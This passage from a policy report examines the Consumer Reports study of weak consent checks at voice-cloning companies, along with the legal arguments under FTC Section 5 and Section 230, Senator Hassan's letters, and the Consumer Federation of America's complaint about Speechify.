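Part of the reason was that PlayHT put fewer limits on free users than some competitors did. Speechify limited them to 1,000 characters at a time, and Lovo gave them lower-quality speech. Descript restricted them to a vocabulary of 1,001 words and replaced everything else with gibberish. The companies probably set these limits to sell subscriptions, and 1,000 characters is still plenty for a scam call.

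Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, appeared to verify permission. It required a signed agreement for every voice and had customers apply through a contact form. Lovo had an optional form for the contact details of the person whose voice was being cloned. Respeecher's process is slow and may be expensive, so it would not suit a service that offers free clones in seconds. Descript's recorded statement was a cheaper option, but PlayHT had nothing like it when Consumer Reports ran its test.

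### Limits of the study

Consumer Reports reviewed only six companies, chosen to show a range of practices, so its finding that four of them relied on self-attestation can't be used to estimate the share across the industry. The researchers also used only one employee's voice, which is enough to show that a company doesn't check consent but gives little evidence of how convincing its clones are for different speakers.

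At least one of the products has changed since the study. Speechify stopped accepting a typed name and email address as a record of consent on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. According to its *Voice cloning consent*, the speaker must now read out a phrase that Speechify supplies, and Speechify compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice in the sample.

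Speechify made the change two months after the Consumer Federation of America published its complaint about the company. The new rule covers developers who use Speechify's API, and the company may treat customers of its other products differently. PlayHT had reportedly closed by then, so the study and TechRadar's article, both from March 2025, are among the last outside checks of its cloning tools.

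Gedye tested safeguards but did not measure how often people misused the products. In February 2024, Consumer Reports asked the public about calls that imitated someone they knew, and hundreds of people responded. A Massachusetts man with more than 60 years of experience in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a caller who sounded like his nephew. A caller posing as a New York woman's grandson told her he had broken his nose.

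These stories suggest that such calls can fool careful people. But nobody Brookman quotes identifies the software behind the call, and some of the callers may not have used any. A human impersonator, for example, could blame a broken nose for not sounding quite right.

Weak safeguards don't necessarily lead to more harm. Whoever made the fake Biden recording used ElevenLabs, although that company had removed cloning from its free plan a year earlier. PlayHT had fewer barriers, but a scammer may choose a tool because it is famous or sounds better. The study shows that PlayHT would have done little to stop a scammer from making a clone, but not how many scammers used it to make one.

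## What Consumer Reports asked for, and what followed

Gedye's report also made recommendations to companies and regulators. Gradient Flow lists eight for companies, three of which concern how they store, secure and train on voice data. The other five would make it harder to clone a voice without consent, or easier to find whoever did it. JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* adds a sixth such measure, blocking the voices of public figures.

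Consumer Reports called it the "bare minimum" for companies to have a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent and to find out who their customers really are, according to letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. PlayHT had no such mechanism and did not establish its customers' real identities.

### What each safeguard would add

With a recorded consent statement, a company has evidence from the speaker and doesn't have to rely on the customer's word. The wording should be unique to each request, or a scammer could reuse an old recording. NBC Miami describes Descript's statement as difficult to fake except with a clone from another service, and in March 2025 PlayHT was making such clones for free. A company that only asks customers to tick a box therefore weakens the checks at other companies. Recording a statement would take most people who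 clone their own voice only a minute or so, but someone who can no longer speak, or who wants to recreate a dead parent's voice, would need another way to prove consent.

Payment details can link a harmful clip to a cardholder, but they don't prove consent, since a customer with a valid card can still upload a stranger's voice. Consumer Reports also wanted "know your customer" practices, which are identity checks like those banks carry out. These requirements would shut out some people who have no card or have good reason to stay anonymous, and a professional criminal may have a stolen card anyway.

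A watermark is a signal hidden in the audio that software can detect but listeners can't hear. It doesn't prevent cloning, but if the company also offered a detection tool, it would help someone find out which company's software made a suspicious recording. It would rarely help during a scam call, because a frightened grandparent wouldn't run the call through a detector. Honest users would lose very little if their audio were watermarked.

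Blocks on cloning public figures' voices, which ElevenLabs already used, work even when the customer lies. They would not protect private individuals, and they would restrict satirists. A politician who wanted to clone her own voice would need an exemption.

Filters for scam phrases check the script instead of the voice. Speechify's software read out the Consumer Federation of America's scam scripts without a flag or warning. PlayHT said in 2023 that it already detected racist and sexually explicit text, so it could probably have checked for requests for bail money too. But scammers can reword a script, and a filter might also block a novelist, or a bank that is making a fraud-awareness video.

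The most demanding proposal was supervised cloning, in which company staff handle the request instead of the customer. An employee can ask questions and notice when the answers make no sense. PlayHT could then no longer offer free clones within seconds, which was much of its appeal. But supervised cloning might suit people who have lost their voice better than an automated check would.

### The Section 5 argument

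Consumer Reports argued that companies with minimal safeguards might already be breaking the law. Gedye told Claburn there was "a good argument" that some of the products violated state consumer laws and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. No court is known to have decided whether a voice-cloning company breaks Section 5 by relying on a tick-box.

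Under the statute, as quoted by the advertisers' association ANA, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. For PlayHT, the practice would be offering free voice clones to almost anonymous customers without checking consent.

Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to voice-cloning companies describe a man who stole around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by convincing them that relatives were in trouble. Victims said the callers had used AI to mimic their loved ones. Losses like these are a substantial injury to the families, but nobody has publicly traced such a call to PlayHT, so causation would be hard to prove. Regulators would have to rely on the words "likely to cause" or find evidence in the company's own records.

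The second part is easier to satisfy for the person whose voice is copied, because people can hardly avoid ever being recorded. PlayHT could reply that the person who gets the call can hang up and call the relative back, which is good advice but hard to follow in a panic. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts how Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia attorney, prepared to wire money after a caller posing as his son claimed to be in jail. He stopped only because his real son happened to phone.

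The third part depends on which benefits are weighed against the injury. Voice cloning has large benefits, but most of them would remain with a consent check. The only ones that count here come from leaving the check out, namely speed, a lower price, and access for people who can't pass it. The Consumer Federation of America makes a similar point about Speechify and argues that live confirmation from the speaker is feasible and commercially reasonable. The case against PlayHT looks fairly strong on this part, especially since Descript was already asking for a recorded statement without charging for clones.

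Section 5 also bans deception, which might have been a simpler basis for a case. PlayHT publicly claimed to have strict moderation and "robust mechanisms" for tracing misuse. If those claims were false and mattered to customers, regulators would not have needed the unfairness test.

### Objections and replies

The FTC has since made the unfairness argument harder to win. In 2024 it took action against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. The commissioners split 3–2 along party lines, and *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* points out that the complaint contained no evidence that anyone had used the reviews to mislead consumers. On 22 December 2025, the two remaining commissioners set aside the order against Rytr, finding that the alleged facts did not violate Section 5, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC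 Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

PlayHT could have said much the same about its own service. Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to demand evidence of consumer harm, particularly for products with both lawful and unlawful uses (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). But a tool that writes reviews can produce honest ones as easily as false ones, whereas a company that clones a stranger's voice has already copied someone without permission, whatever the customer does next. Wiggin and Dana note that the FTC also promised to keep pursuing those who "use AI to violate the law", which describes the scammer better than the company that supplied the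 voice.

If a scammer can download an open-source cloning program and run it at home, a check at PlayHT prevents less harm. Gedye acknowledged this but thought it still worthwhile to push American companies to do better. Her argument holds for casual misuse, since using a website that needs only an email address is easier than installing software. It is weaker for organised gangs. Hassan's letters cite security researchers at NCC Group who found real-time cloning within reach of people with "limited technical and financial means".

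Anyone planning a fraud will tick the box promising consent, though a company might also argue that any injury is the fault of the customer who lied. In earlier guidance, summarised in JD Supra's *The Use of Deepfakes and Voice Clones*, the FTC told companies to consider foreseeable misuse at the design stage and take all reasonable precautions before launch. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), a federal appeals court upheld liability for a company whose website let customers create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. However, the guidance was only a blog post, and Neovi had seen a great deal of actual fraud.

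The last objection is that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives cloning companies immunity. The law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, but it does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the content. The Consumer Federation of America argues that a cloning company creates the audio itself, because the customer supplies a short clip and some text, and the company's model produces new speech.

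The Federation relies on three appeals court decisions. In Roommates.com, the court denied immunity to a housing website that made users state discriminatory preferences through drop-down menus. In Lemmon v. Snap, the court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned the company's design rather than users' posts. Relying on a tick-box is also a design choice, so Lemmon seems a closer comparison than Roommates.com. In Doe v. Internet Brands, the court allowed a claim because it concerned the company's own failure to warn rather than its role as a publisher. The Federation likens this to Speechify's failure to add safeguards, especially after Consumer Reports published its findings.

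The Roommates.com decision can also help companies. The court left the website immune for what users wrote in an open comments box, and PlayHT could have compared its text field to that box, since the customer chose both the voice and the words. None of the three cases involved synthetic speech, so the question remains open. The Federation also cites Section 230's exceptions for federal criminal law and for state laws consistent with Section 230. The criminal law exception doesn't cover Section 5, which is not a criminal law, and the state law exception helps little if a court finds that the state claim conflicts with the immunity.

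### The proposed rule and the petition

A specific rule would avoid some of these disputes. In 2024 the FTC banned the impersonation of governments and businesses. It then proposed to extend the ban to individuals and, as the FTC put it in a comment on voice cloning, to prohibit giving scammers the means to impersonate others. The second part would matter most to companies like PlayHT because it would apply to suppliers that knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their product for impersonation.

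*Comments of Consumer Reports* (Brookman and Gedye, 2024) supported the extension on 30 April 2024, almost a year before Consumer Reports published its test. The organisation told the FTC that the rule was well within the agency's Section 5 authority. It is debatable whether a company that relies on a tick-box for consent has "reason to know". PlayHT must have known that some people misuse voice clones, but it may have known nothing about a particular customer.

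By March 2025 the proposal seemed to have stalled. Gedye told Claburn that states might be more likely to act than the federal government, given the administration's efforts to eliminate regulators.

Consumer Reports still pressed the FTC to act, delivering a petition with more than 75,000 signatures in August 2025. Its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* asked the agency to investigate voice-cloning companies under Section 5 and resume work on the rule, and asked state attorneys general to open their own investigations. The petition text, *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!*, also called for enough FTC staff to do the work. It asked the agency to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud", a narrower demand than the Section 5 argument, because a practice can be unfair even if the company didn't know about a particular fraud.

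The FTC does not appear to have finished the rule since then. When the Consumer Federation of America complained about Speechify in July 2026, it relied on Section 5 and state laws. It would presumably have cited a federal ban on impersonating individuals if one had existed.

### Senator Hassan's letters

On 16 April 2026, Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. The first three, along with PlayHT, were the four companies that Consumer Reports had found relying on self-attestation. PlayHT had reportedly closed by then and received no letter. Descript and Resemble AI, which had at least tried to check consent, did not receive one either. VEED was not in the Consumer Reports study, but it was one of the tools in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2024 test.

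Hassan cited the Consumer Reports findings and asked each company ten sets of questions. She asked how they verified a speaker's consent, whether they required audio recorded in real time and, if not, why not. She also asked how many attempts at non-consensual cloning they had detected, and how many of those they had caught only after making the clone. A company that relies on a tick-box would struggle to answer these last two questions, because it can't reliably tell which clones lack consent.

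Hassan asked whether customers had to supply authentic, non-public audio of the speaker, a safeguard Consumer Reports is not known to have recommended. Such a rule would stop a scammer who had only a clip from social media, but not a former partner who had saved the speaker's voice messages. Hassan also asked whether the companies' contracts specified who was liable for misuse. PlayHT's contracts had put that liability on the customer.

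None of the four companies appears to have replied publicly, though they may have answered privately. The letters set no deadline, and as the committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party, Hassan could not normally compel an answer on her own. On 2 November 2026 she said in Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026) that the private sector had a "spotty record" on scams. She discussed banks and social media platforms, but not the voice-cloning companies.

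Hassan may soon be in a stronger position. According to CP24's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), she will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans an early hearing on AI risks. She announced the hearing after investigators got chatbots to plan terrorist attacks, so it may not cover voice cloning.

### The Speechify complaint

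The Consumer Federation of America sent its complaint about Speechify to the FTC and state attorneys general on 27 July 2026. Such a complaint asks officials to investigate but does not start a lawsuit. The Federation's testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They also used a Joe Biden speech to recreate the message from the fake New Hampshire robocall.

The complaint centres on a practice PlayHT had also used. Speechify asked customers to tick a box and type a name, but the name could be false or different for every clone. The Federation argues that Speechify had known this was inadequate since at least the Consumer Reports investigation, and treats its failure to answer Gedye's questions as confirmation. That silence proves little by itself, but Speechify could hardly claim after March 2025 that nobody had pointed out the problem.

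The Federation calls the tick-box unfair, and also deceptive because it makes people think there is a real safeguard. The deception charge is less convincing, since customers who tick the box can see that nobody checks their answer. The Federation's case against Speechify's marketing is stronger. The company advertised that its technology could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling the voice of a loved one, while its terms banned deceptive clones made without consent.

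The complaint also cites newer state laws, which may matter more if the FTC stays cautious. Pennsylvania, for example, penalises creating or distributing a forged digital likeness without the person's consent. The Federation argues that Speechify broke this law both by helping customers make clones and, more directly, by selling an imitation of Barack Obama's voice.

### Official action against the six companies

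As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor any state attorney general appears to have brought a public case against any of the six companies over consent. They could be investigating without having announced it, and the Speechify complaint was only about four months old.

Private plaintiffs have got further. In Lehrman v. Lovo, plaintiffs sued Lovo in New York, accusing it of misleading them and selling unauthorised clones of their voices. On 10 July 2025 the judge rejected their trademark claims and most of their copyright theories, but let a contract claim and claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws continue, according to *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025). Because the case concerns Lovo's own conduct, the ruling doesn't settle whether a company is liable when a customer uploads someone else's voice and ticks a box confirming consent.
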